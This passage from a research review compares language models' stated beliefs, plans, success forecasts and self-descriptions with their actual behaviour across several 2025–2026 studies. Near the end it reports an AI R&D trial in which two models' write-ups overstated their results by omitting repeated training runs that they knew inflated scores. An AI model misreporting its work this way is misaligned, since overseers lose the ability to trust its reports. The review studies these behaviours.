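The team also trained smaller versions of Gemma2 by rewarding them for good results. After training, the smallest version tried 12 percentage points more of the available buttons. The paper concludes that such training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but it reports the gap's size only for the 27B version without this training.

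### Ordering stock with hidden problems

In the bandit game, the history of rewards contains everything needed to calculate the best button. In most practical tasks, an agent also has to work out what situation it is in. If it does badly, it may have misread the situation, or it may have read it correctly and still done the wrong thing. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) presents a test designed to tell these two failures apart.

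The model's task is to order stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks while keeping the total cost low. The importer starts with 80 units and sells about 20 a week. Sea freight costs about $4 a unit and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit, arrives the following week and carries at most 20 units. Each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week, and each sale lost because stock has run out costs $20.

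Six hidden factors affect these costs: demand, the health of the cheapest supplier, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each switches randomly between normal and troubled conditions, and the model is given only symptoms, such as how many days ships wait for a berth. The supplier's scorecard is one grade too high, and a real canal closure looks exactly like a false alarm in its first week. The model's actions don't affect the hidden factors, so the designers can fix all 26 weeks of events in advance and test every policy against them.

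Every week the model must submit a written rationale with its order, or the simulation does not advance. A second language model, GPT-5 mini, reads only the rationale and lists the factors that the rationale describes as current problems. Each run therefore yields 26 stated beliefs to compare with 26 orders.

Deb and Krishnan place the cost of each run between those of two reference policies. The floor policy ignores all the symptoms. Each week it orders enough to bring stock and shipments in transit up to a fixed level:

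S = μL + zσ√L

Average weekly demand is μ = 20, with a standard deviation of σ = 4, and an order has to cover L = 4 weeks. With a safety factor of z = 1.67, the level is 80 + 13.4, or about 93 units.

The upper reference policy uses Bayes' rule to update, from each week's symptoms, the probability of every condition that each factor could be in. It then draws about 200 possible futures from these probabilities, estimates what a short list of orders and other measures would cost in each, and takes the cheapest. The skill score is the share of the possible saving that a model achieves:

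skill = (cost of floor policy − cost of model) / (cost of floor policy − cost of upper reference)

In one case, the floor policy, a simple rule that ignores the symptoms, cost $9,101. The upper reference cost $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 cost $8,539. The model saved $562 out of a possible $2,169, for a score of 0.26. A score below 0 means that the model would have done better to follow the floor policy.

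The upper reference is a policy that receives the same weekly report as the model. If it also had access to the hidden factors, the model's shortfall would reflect both missing information and bad decisions, with no way to separate the two. In the first week of a canal closure, for example, such a policy would reroute its ships immediately because it had information confirming the closure. A model that waited a week would pay more, even if waiting was reasonable on the evidence it had.

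Even when the model and the reference policy have the same evidence, the reference policy also knows the true probabilities with which problems begin and end, while the model gets only a description in words. The model can also draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence. We can attribute its shortfall to its actions only if we know from its rationales that it understood the situation.

### Similar diagnoses, different costs

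Deb and Krishnan ran four models once on each of 50 fixed sequences of events. The sequences contained 283 periods of trouble in total.

| Model | Problems noticed | Average delay | Average skill score | Runs cheaper than the floor policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
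| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models noticed similar things but spent very different amounts. The two with negative scores were slightly faster to name a problem. DeepSeek's average was low largely because of some very bad runs. Its median score was 0.15, and it beat the floor policy more often than Grok did.

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models' failures come from their decisions, not from how they read the situation. This is plausible, but a model can easily count as having "noticed" a factor. The grader accepts a symptom alone, so a model that mentions a rejected batch gets credit for noticing a quality problem. To do this, it only has to repeat the inspection result, which has its own heading in the weekly report. False alarms carry no penalty, so a model that named all six factors every week would score 100% with no delay. A rationale that names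 the port also does not show whether the model expects the blockage to last one week or eight, which matters a great deal for the next order.

The study measures the knowing-doing gap most directly by the share of correctly diagnosed weeks in which the model still ran out of stock. This share ranges from 24% for Grok to 34% for Claude Sonnet 5. In sequences with long port congestion, it is between 34% and 43% for every model. These figures are hard to interpret, although they look like clear cases of models failing to act on correct diagnoses.

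The models ran out of stock less often in troubled weeks that they failed to diagnose (11% to 19% of cases) than in those they diagnosed. Diagnosis presumably does not cause shortages. As Deb and Krishnan point out, severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to withstand. A shortage may also result from an order placed three weeks earlier, before there was anything to diagnose. The study does not report how often the upper reference policy ran out in the same weeks, so it is unclear how many of these shortages a good decision could have prevented.

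The measure also leaves out the cost of protection. In the sequences with long congestion, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest stockout rate of the four models, but it also had the highest skill score, 0.70, and beat the floor policy in every one of those sequences.

### Doing too much

An agent that buys enough protection will rarely run out of stock, but it can easily spend more than the shortages would have cost. In one sequence, the canal closed for two weeks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised the closure, fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew units in and ordered another 80 by sea, when 117 were already on the way and it was selling about 20 a week. It still had to pay the fees and storage costs after the canal reopened, and the run ended with a skill score of −1.45.

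Claude Sonnet 5 also overreacted at times. In each of its nine runs below the floor, it spent more on air freight than the total amount by which its costs exceeded the floor policy's. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so the model was responding to actual problems but paying too much.

GPT-5.4 tended the other way. In 87% of the sequences with a price spike it never fixed its freight rate, and in 63% of those with quality failures it never ordered an inspection, although it named these problems in its rationales. Deb and Krishnan treat this as underreaction, but some of it may have been sensible, because an inspection can cost more than it saves even when the model has diagnosed a quality problem correctly. An inspection costs $40 and rescues about 70% of the defective units. When quality is at its worst, 6% of units are defective, so a batch of 20 contains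 1.2 of them on average and an inspection rescues 0.84. Each rescued unit saves $15 in rework and at most $20 for a lost sale, so the inspection is worth at most about $29.

Sonnet 5 underreacted in one long port blockage, and its rationales make the reason fairly clear. It identified the congestion in week 16. By week 22 it had no stock left, but it wrote that the 104 units in transit would last four to five weeks, and it ordered nothing. Those units were held up by the congestion it had already identified. Four weeks without stock cost it between $660 and $823 each. As in Gemma's reply about the buttons, the action fits the conclusion the model wrote down. The mistake was in concluding that the delayed shipments would be enough.

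### What a model's internal activity reveals

A rationale shows only what the model put into words. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) also examines the internal activity of three open models as they played games with hidden information. The study could therefore separate the evidence in the game, the belief decoded from the model's internal activity, the belief the model stated and the action it took.

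In the simplest game, two players choose A or B at the same time, round after round. The payoffs are public, but the model has to infer the fixed probability that its opponent plays A. The team measured the model's internal belief by training a linear probe, a simple statistical formula that estimates this probability from the numbers inside the network just before it answers. They measured its stated belief by giving it the same history in a separate prompt and asking for the probability. To record its action, they had it reply with a single letter and no written reasoning.

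Across three games and five kinds of hidden information, the probes were more accurate than the models' statements in four cases. Sobotka and colleagues then calculated how the models would have done if they had acted on their beliefs. If p is the believed probability that the opponent plays A, the best action is the one with the highest

p × (payoff if the opponent plays A) + (1 − p) × (payoff if the opponent plays B)

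Applying this rule to the internal beliefs would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of the games. Using the stated beliefs instead would also have done better than the models' own play.

The 95% figure is less dramatic than it sounds because the comparison uses the probabilities that a model gives to A and B, so a model that was 99% likely to choose correctly would still count as improvable. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B got only 34% of the way from random choice to perfect play, and the team reached the same conclusion when they used only each model's most probable letter. But not all of this loss comes from a failure to use beliefs about the opponent. Because payoffs were drawn at random, in about half of the games one action should have the higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so the model can choose correctly without any belief about the opponent.

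Some of the errors came from a preference for the letter A and had nothing to do with the opponent. The models often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the better action, but gave B a much lower probability when B was better. They still preferred the letter A after the team swapped the order of the options.

To test whether the internal beliefs influence actions, the researchers altered the network's activity in the direction the probe had identified. In the simple game, this moved the model's choices towards those that fit the new belief in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In a poker game, the effect on one of the models was close to chance. Writing the belief into the prompt changed the actions much more but did not reliably raise the payoffs. In SimpleToM, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved greatly when it was reminded of its own answer. This may be because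 Mary's behaviour follows almost directly from what she knows, while a belief about an opponent is useful only after a calculation.

In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model whose internal activity is not public, the gap between stated beliefs and actions largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

The models could also act well when neither the probe nor their own statements identified the opponent correctly. In one version, they had to work out from payoff tables which of two types of opponent they faced. Accuracy in identifying the type was low, sometimes close to chance, but Llama 3.1 70B chose the best action 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest it may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without first working out the type. If so, a wrong answer about the opponent would have been a poor guide to how well the model could play.

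### Whether agents keep to their plans

A plan describes the coming actions in more detail than a belief does. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models choose a type of plan, write the plan and then carry out the task. The types were predefined plans, which stay fixed; sequential plans, which change as results come in; hierarchical plans, which divide the task into subgoals; and search plans, which set out several alternatives to try. Each model acted one step at a time with its own plan in the prompt, but the harness did not force it to follow the plan.

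A rule-based checker counted a plan as followed if all the steps it could check occurred in the declared order, even with other actions in between. The models followed 22% to 27% of their plans in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and 12% to 25% in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. They followed 28% to 45% in Mind2Web and 42% to 68% in WebArena, both web-browsing benchmarks.

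This standard is strict because a single missing step fails the whole plan, so longer plans will fail more often even if every step is equally likely to be carried out. This effect explains most of the decline with length in Mind2Web, where the models followed 25% to 39% of plans with four or five steps and 13% to 31% of those with six or seven. In ALFWorld, the rate fell much faster for two of the three models, and Gemma-4-26B's dropped from 50% to 5%.

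The exact percentages are uncertain because it is hard to say what counts as keeping a plan. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed at only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the checker agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Departing from a plan is also not always a failure, since agents are supposed to revise sequential plans, and a sensible agent will drop a step that turns out to be impossible.

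The written plans made little difference to success. With a plan in its prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate went from 44% to 48% in ALFWorld and from 38% to 36% in SWE-bench. Oota and colleagues also built separate software for each type of plan that forces the agent to follow the plan's structure. The software for search plans raised DeepSeek's success rate in ALFWorld to 92%, but it carries out several plans and keeps the most promising result, so part of the gain probably comes from the additional attempts.

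The software for predefined plans gives a better comparison, because it carries out one plan from start to finish. In ALFWorld, it raised DeepSeek's success rate from 48% to 56% and Qwen3.6's from 54% to 55%. Gemma-4-26B improved from 15% to 52%, but it had scored only 11% with the ordinary harness and no plan, so that harness may simply have suited it badly. Failure to follow the plan does not seem to have lowered the other two models' success rates very much.

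### Why statements and actions differ

These gaps could arise because acting requires a skill that stating a belief does not. This explanation fits STOCKTAKE well. After recognising that the port is congested, a model still has to estimate when its shipments will arrive and what protection is worth paying for, which the upper reference policy does by simulating about 200 futures. Models without that skill could notice the same problems and still order too much or too little, as these models did. The bandit result is harder to explain this way, since a model that has all the scores only needs to pick the highest.

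It is also possible that the statement has little influence on the action. The weak effect of altering internal beliefs and the small benefit from written plans are both consistent with this. In KAware, too, Qwen3-235B often left out tools that it had just marked as essential, though it marked them in a separate run. But Gemma's green button and Sonnet 5's missing orders do not fit, because in both cases the model did what its last sentence implied. Such a case counts as a knowing-doing gap if the grader takes the earlier, correct sentence as the model's belief. If the grader takes the conclusion instead, the model reasoned badly and then acted accordingly.

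Finally, the statement may be a fluent guess that sounds like an expert but isn't based on an assessment of the situation. Gemma's account of the UCB algorithm shows some signs of this. The formula is standard textbook material, and in the sample reply the model gives the blue button a score of 1.17 when its own formula yields about 1.6. The plans in ALFWorld may be similar, since another language model's ratings of their quality correlated with success at 0.18 at most. But guessing can't explain the results in the strategic games, where the models' stated beliefs were good enough to support better play than the models managed.

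Researchers could test these explanations by changing a model's statement and checking whether its action changes. Suppose they replaced "the port is congested" with "the port is clear" in a model's rationale before it placed its order. If the order stayed the same, the statement would not be affecting it. If the order changed but costs stayed high even with accurate statements, the model would lack skill at ordering. Sobotka and colleagues came closest to this test when they wrote beliefs into the prompt. The actions changed a good deal but the payoffs did not reliably improve, so the more likely explanation in those games is that the models lacked skill in using the beliefs.

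## Forecasts of success checked against results

A forecast of success is easier to grade than a rationale or a plan, because the test records whether the model succeeded. Graders often have to use judgement to decide whether a rationale contains the right belief or whether an agent has kept to its plan.

### Too confident, but in the right order

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80% succeed, and likewise at every other level. Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the share of tasks that succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher forecasts to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. A forecaster can discriminate well even if it is poorly calibrated.

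Researchers usually measure discrimination by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose a model makes these forecasts for six tasks:

| Task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
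| A | 98% | solved |
| B | 95% | failed |
| C | 92% | solved |
| D | 90% | failed |
| E | 88% | failed |
| F | 85% | failed |

The average forecast is 91% and the model solved 33% of the tasks, so it is overconfident by 58 percentage points. But the solved task has the higher forecast in seven of the eight possible pairs of a solved task and a failed one, which gives an AUROC of 7/8, or 0.88. The model failed tasks D, E and F, so giving those three to a person instead would not have reduced the number it solved.

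A second forecaster that gave every task a 33% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among tasks, with an AUROC of 0.5. It would still do better than the first forecaster on the Brier score, with 0.22 against 0.54. This common measure averages the squared difference between each forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better.

### Coding tasks and paid contracts

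*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on forecasts. The simplest used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks. The model read a task and replied with only a percentage for its chance of success, after a warning that predicting success and then failing would have serious consequences. It wrote the code in a separate conversation. The researchers turned off built-in reasoning because a reasoning model could have solved the task in its reasoning before giving the percentage.

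Every model was overconfident, and most ranked tasks better than chance. Stronger models were not generally better forecasters. The Claude family was the only one in which overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose. Its more capable models also seemed better at ranking tasks, although most Claude models still ranked them less well than several of the Llama and GPT models did.

In the second experiment, a model saw nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. For each contract, it made a forecast and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result, gaining $1 for correct code and losing $1 for wrong code. The team drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half the contracts overall were solvable.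 A model that accepted everything would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

Experience helped only some models. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of them, and it made money. No model lost its overconfidence entirely. At the ninth contract, all of them still forecast success more than half the time on average, despite a prompt to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

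Sonnet earned more without getting better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. It could rank them to some extent from the start, but a model that accepts every contract gains nothing from ranking them. Suppose a model accepts half the contracts and can solve 70% of those. It earns 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 20 cents per contract offered. If it made the same forecasts but accepted every contract, it would earn zero.

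The choice of tasks limits what the contracts show about self-knowledge. Since the original models all succeeded on one group of tasks and all failed on the other, a model could separate the groups by judging how hard each task is for language models in general, without knowing anything about its own strengths.

### Sensible decisions from bad numbers

Barkan and colleagues describe the models' decisions as approximately rational given their forecasts. If a model's chance of success is p, accepting a contract earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so a contractor who cares only about average profit should accept whenever p is above 50%. A more cautious contractor can reasonably set a higher threshold but should apply it consistently.

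The models did stick to thresholds, accepting a contract when their forecast chance of success was high enough. The team grouped the contracts by how much profit the model had at the time and found the threshold that best fitted its decisions in each group. These thresholds accounted for nearly all the choices. If a model has a threshold of 70% and forecasts an 85% chance of success, accepting the contract is the right decision given that forecast. If the real chance is 50%, the model will make no money this way because its forecast is wrong.

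High thresholds also explain how a small change in forecasts can produce a large change in behaviour. If a model's threshold is 80% and most of its forecasts fall from 85% to 75%, it goes from accepting most contracts to declining most of them, even though its forecasts are still far too optimistic.

To measure this caution, the team assumed that a model is indifferent between accepting and declining when its forecast equals its threshold p. If w is the profit so far and u(w) is how much the model values that profit, then

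p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, a threshold of 70% at zero profit gives u(−1) = −2.3, so losing a dollar weighs 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense.

Barkan and colleagues count it as further evidence of rationality that u(w) always rises with profit. But the equation guarantees this. It can be rearranged as

p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

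If one extra dollar has positive value, the next must too, for any threshold between 0 and 1. The real evidence is how well the forecasts fit the decisions, and it is weaker than it looks for models that accept nearly everything, because almost any low threshold will fit them. The models also wrote each forecast immediately before the decision, in the same line, which may have made the two more consistent.

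Even so, these models mostly acted in line with their forecasts, unlike Gemma2 27B in the bandit game. This may be because comparing one number with a threshold is hard to get wrong.

### Forecasts during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment tested whether models' forecasts improve once they have started a task and seen what it involves. Ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, the model estimated its chance of finishing successfully, and after submitting, it estimated the chance that its repair worked.

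Most of the models did not become less overconfident as they worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better after submission than after the first call. The Sonnet models' confidence at first rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which improved this separation, but it later rose gradually on tasks they failed too. Models with reasoning turned on forecast no better than models without it.

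In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs that change 107 lines of code on average. Another copy estimated the first copy's chance of success at several points. This second copy could read the code and the task description before the attempt, and also the finished repair afterwards, but it could never run anything. These forecasts are about an agent built on the same model, so they are self-descriptions only in a loose sense.

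Each cell in the table gives the average forecast, followed by the AUROC in brackets. "After a bug search" refers to a version of the final review in which the prompt told the model to look for faults before giving its estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | After the work | After a bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
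| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

The overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance. The AUROC values are much less certain, because each rests on only 22 to 35 successes. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues give seven intervals in their text, and only the one for Claude after a bug search (0.51 to 0.76) lies entirely above 0.50, the value expected from guessing. The study therefore leaves open whether most of the forecasts ranked the tasks better than guessing would.

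Kaddour's team found that all three models ranked tasks slightly better before seeing the repair than after. They suspect that a plausible repair reassures the reviewer. On one task, the forecast was 45% beforehand because the exact name of a browser setting would be hard to know without an outside reference. The forecast rose to 82% after the reviewer saw a tidy-looking repair, but the repair failed. This could well happen often, but none of the differences is significant, and the three models' results are not independent because they come from the same 100 tasks. Barkan and colleagues, using 499 tasks, found that four models ranked tasks better at the end. Those models had done the work themselves and could run code, whereas Kaddour's reviewers could only read.

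The forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected partway through tasks fell sharply. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate of 27%. Its forecasts fell on both solved and failed tasks, and slightly further on the solved ones. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52, so the lower average did not reflect better recognition of failures.

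### Lower numbers or better information

A prompt that lowers all forecasts will improve the calibration of an overconfident model even if the model learns nothing. Kaddour and colleagues checked whether this explains the effect of asking for bugs. They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts forecasts into groups of similar size, such as 70% to 80%, and averages the distance between forecast and reality across the groups:

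ECE = sum over groups of (share of tasks in the group) × |average forecast − success rate|

The bug search reduced this error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points on repairs that worked and by 12 on repairs that didn't, so the search had only made its forecasts less confident overall. Claude's fell by 8 points on repairs that worked and by 16 on repairs that didn't, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. These two models may have found some of the faults, but there were so few tasks that neither difference is statistically significant.

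For GPT, a simple statistical correction called Platt scaling worked better than the bug-search prompt. It fits a curve that converts each stated forecast into a success rate estimated from the results. Applying it to the ordinary forecasts reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01. The bug search also cost more than twice as much per repair as the ordinary review ($0.52 against $0.23).

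A forecaster can have a low ECE without being able to tell which tasks the agent will complete. One that answered 35% every time would have an ECE of zero on these tasks. The curve only stretches or shifts the forecasts without changing their order, so GPT's AUROC would still be 0.58 even with an ECE of 0.01. The curve also needs results from tasks the agent has already attempted, so somebody has to run an acting test first.

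### Small and large models at the command line

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, measured outcomes more carefully than either of the earlier teams. They ran each model up to 32 times on every task to get a success rate instead of a single pass or fail. The tasks require an agent to work through a computer's command line, for example to configure a service or repair a program. The forecasts were based on the task description alone, and the team used the average of five for each task.

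GLM-5.2 is an open model with 744 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B each have 9 billion, and Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. Each forecast below is the model's success rate plus its reported overconfidence.

| Model | TBLite: solved | TBLite: forecast | Terminal-Bench 2.1: solved | Terminal-Bench 2.1: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
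| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

The forecasts rank the two small models in the wrong order. Qwen3.5-9B forecast a higher success rate than Tmax-9B on both benchmarks, but its actual rate was lower on both. On TBLite the forecasts differ by only three points and the actual rates by 13, so a buyer who relied on the forecasts would at best have missed a large difference.

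Suvarna and colleagues conclude that small models are less well calibrated, and the gaps support this conclusion. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are harder to interpret because they also depend on how often each model succeeds. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, Tmax-9B about 0.30 and Qwen3.5-9B 0.40. Each would have scored better by forecasting its own true success rate s for every task. That would give a score of s × (1 − s), which is 0.20 for GLM-5.2, 0.25 for Tmax-9B and 0.24 for Qwen3.5-9B. GLM-5.2 scored well largely because it usually succeeds, so habitually high forecasts raise its score only slightly.

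In one of the team's examples, a task about a web connection with login tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast 88% success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Both may have been estimating how hard the task sounded. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and solved it once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and solved it 29 times. Qwen3.5-9B, the smaller model, evidently has some idea of its limits, but not a reliable one.

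### Blocked tasks and finished work

A task can also fail because it is impossible. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) made blocked versions of feasible tasks, such as a request to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. They asked GPT-5.5 for the probability that a task was feasible, which is a judgement about the task and not a forecast of the model's own success.

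On held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench, the AUROC was 0.89, much higher than anything in Kaddour's study. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it makes sense that a model would spot a missing record more easily than its own weakness. On a set of retail customer-service tasks, the AUROC for GPT-5.5 with its original harness was only 0.63.

An agent could judge well which tasks were feasible and still fail most of them. Chen and colleagues used automated search to find better harnesses for the retail tasks, and with two of these harnesses the agent judged feasibility about equally well (AUROC 0.86 and 0.83). It solved 28% of the feasible tasks held back from the search with the first harness and 59% with the second. The search that produced the first harness had rewarded only correct refusals, while the search that produced the second had also rewarded completed tasks.

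For models released since mid-2026, the best evidence concerns finished work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents sequences of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the last. An agent submitted its work when it believed a request was complete, so each submission amounts to a claim of success. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 84% of the requests, while GPT-6 Astra completed 75%.

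The team then had the same ten models review finished code, half of it correct. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The three OpenAI models were stricter, but they also rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. As with GPT in the bug search, the stricter models rejected more but were little better at telling correct code from wrong code.

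The sample was hard because agents had already submitted every piece of wrong code in it, so it left out the mistakes an agent would catch by itself. The 53% therefore doesn't measure these models' accuracy on ordinary code, but the mistakes in the sample are the kind for which a user would want a second opinion.

Research has no hidden test to show whether it succeeded, so readers depend more on the write-up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by Owen and Bye of the research group Epoch AI, describes a trial in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new training method. The benchmark was a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, or 35% on a generous count. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

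Both write-ups overstated the results. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Both also presented their methods as more novel than they were. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups misled by omission rather than by saying anything directly untrue.

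This failing differs from an overly high forecast because it was at least partly in what the models chose to report. The models recognised in their working notes that the repeats would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so better self-knowledge would not have fixed the problem. The trial covered two models and one research problem, too little to estimate how often this happens.

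### Uses for an overconfident forecast

A forecast that ranks tasks better than chance can help with triage. A company with a thousand software faults could give its agent those with the highest forecasts and send the rest to engineers or a stronger model. It would still make many mistakes, because at an AUROC of 0.62 the forecast ranks a task the agent can solve below one it can't in 38 of 100 pairs. But asking for a forecast takes little compute, and even a weak ranking may be useful where a failed attempt does little harm.

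Forecasts cannot replace a measured success rate, and no standard correction would make them accurate. Forecasts made before any work began were 13 points too high for GLM-5.2 on TBLite and 77 points too high for Gemini 3 Pro, while Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts at the three-quarter mark were 10 points too low. Forecasts also vary with the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.2-Codex's average forecast fell by 12 points when the prompt told it to look for bugs.

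A correction for overconfidence measured for one model with one prompt may carry over to similar tasks. In the terminal study, success rates fell by 11 to 23 points from TBLite to Terminal-Bench 2.1, but overconfidence grew by only two or three points. Subtracting each model's TBLite overconfidence from its forecasts for the harder benchmark would have predicted success rates of 64%, 34% and 25%, close to the actual 62%, 32% and 22%. If this holds elsewhere, it could reduce the testing needed, but both benchmarks contain terminal tasks, and measuring the correction still required the models to attempt the TBLite tasks.

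Training could improve the forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents that learn to state, at each step, the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. The training method already has the agent try each task several times, so the results of those attempts serve as labels for training the forecasts. The paper reports that this turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal of the outcome.

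A poor forecast is evidence of weak self-knowledge, not of weak ability at the task. If one model forecasts 60% success and another forecasts 95%, but both solve 60% of the tasks, they have the same success rate. Gemini 3 Pro forecast 99% and achieved 22%, and the forecast doesn't change that success rate. A model can also show excellent self-knowledge without showing any skill, by correctly predicting that it will fail every task.

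The separation is less clear when an agent works alone, because it has to decide when the work is finished. Cuadron and Gupta's agents often had the skill to repair mistakes they had not noticed. Without any message, GPT-6 Astra repaired 12% of its newly failing tests by the next request. After a message saying only that verification had failed, and with one chance to repair its work, it repaired 39%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the rate rose from 30% to 60%.

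## Questionnaires about a model's own tendencies checked against its behaviour

Unlike a forecast about a single task, a questionnaire covers how a model usually behaves, so studies that check questionnaires against behaviour mostly measure tendencies, such as caution or generosity, and not capabilities. They still provide evidence about whether self-description is a reliable way to test models. A model that forecasts success on a coding task and then fails may have misjudged how hard the task was. But keeping an answer when a user disagrees takes hardly any skill, so if a model calls itself independent and then gives in, the problem is more likely to be its description of itself. Poor descriptions of tendencies don't prove that models are equally poor at describing their capabilities.

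### Personality tests and a card game

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models two questionnaires designed for people. One measures the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other measures self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. The models also did adapted psychology tasks. In a card game, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some cards earn points and others lose them. In a test of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, they answered a moral dilemma, then answered it again after reading that the user disagreed. Other tasks measured how strongly the models linked social groups with good or bad words, and how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

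Psychologists know roughly how these traits relate to behaviour in people, such as that extraverted people take more risks. The team used this to predict the direction of the link between each trait and each task. Only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the predicted direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some large models did better. GPT-4o matched the predicted direction in 68% of cases and Qwen3-235B in 82%, though only Qwen's result was clearly above chance.

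These results are weaker evidence against self-description than they look. The team analysed the models separately, so each model's scores varied only with the system prompt, the sampling temperature and the random seed. The analysis therefore tests whether a model behaves more agreeably under the settings that make its answers more agreeable. Much of that variation is probably noise, and a model could describe its average behaviour accurately and still score near 50%. The models also made no claims about cards, so a model that calls itself talkative and then turns over few cards has departed from a human pattern without saying anything false.

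The team's experiment with personas is more convincing. They told the models to be agreeable, or to have strong self-regulation, and then tried to infer from the scores whether a persona was in use. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness was associated with about 52 times higher odds that the model had the agreeable persona (e^3.95). The same rise in sycophancy was associated with only 3% higher odds (e^0.03). The coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 depending on how the team worded the persona, still far below the one for the questionnaire.

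Han and colleagues conclude that personas change how a model describes itself without changing its behaviour much. This may be partly because the team built the personas from words that describe the trait, so a model can answer the questionnaire by repeating the prompt. To change its behaviour, it would have to work out how an agreeable character responds when a user disagrees about a moral dilemma, and such a character could politely hold its ground. The self-regulation persona also raised self-reported conscientiousness more than self-reported self-regulation, which suggests that the answers followed loose associations between words.

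### Questions about what models actually do

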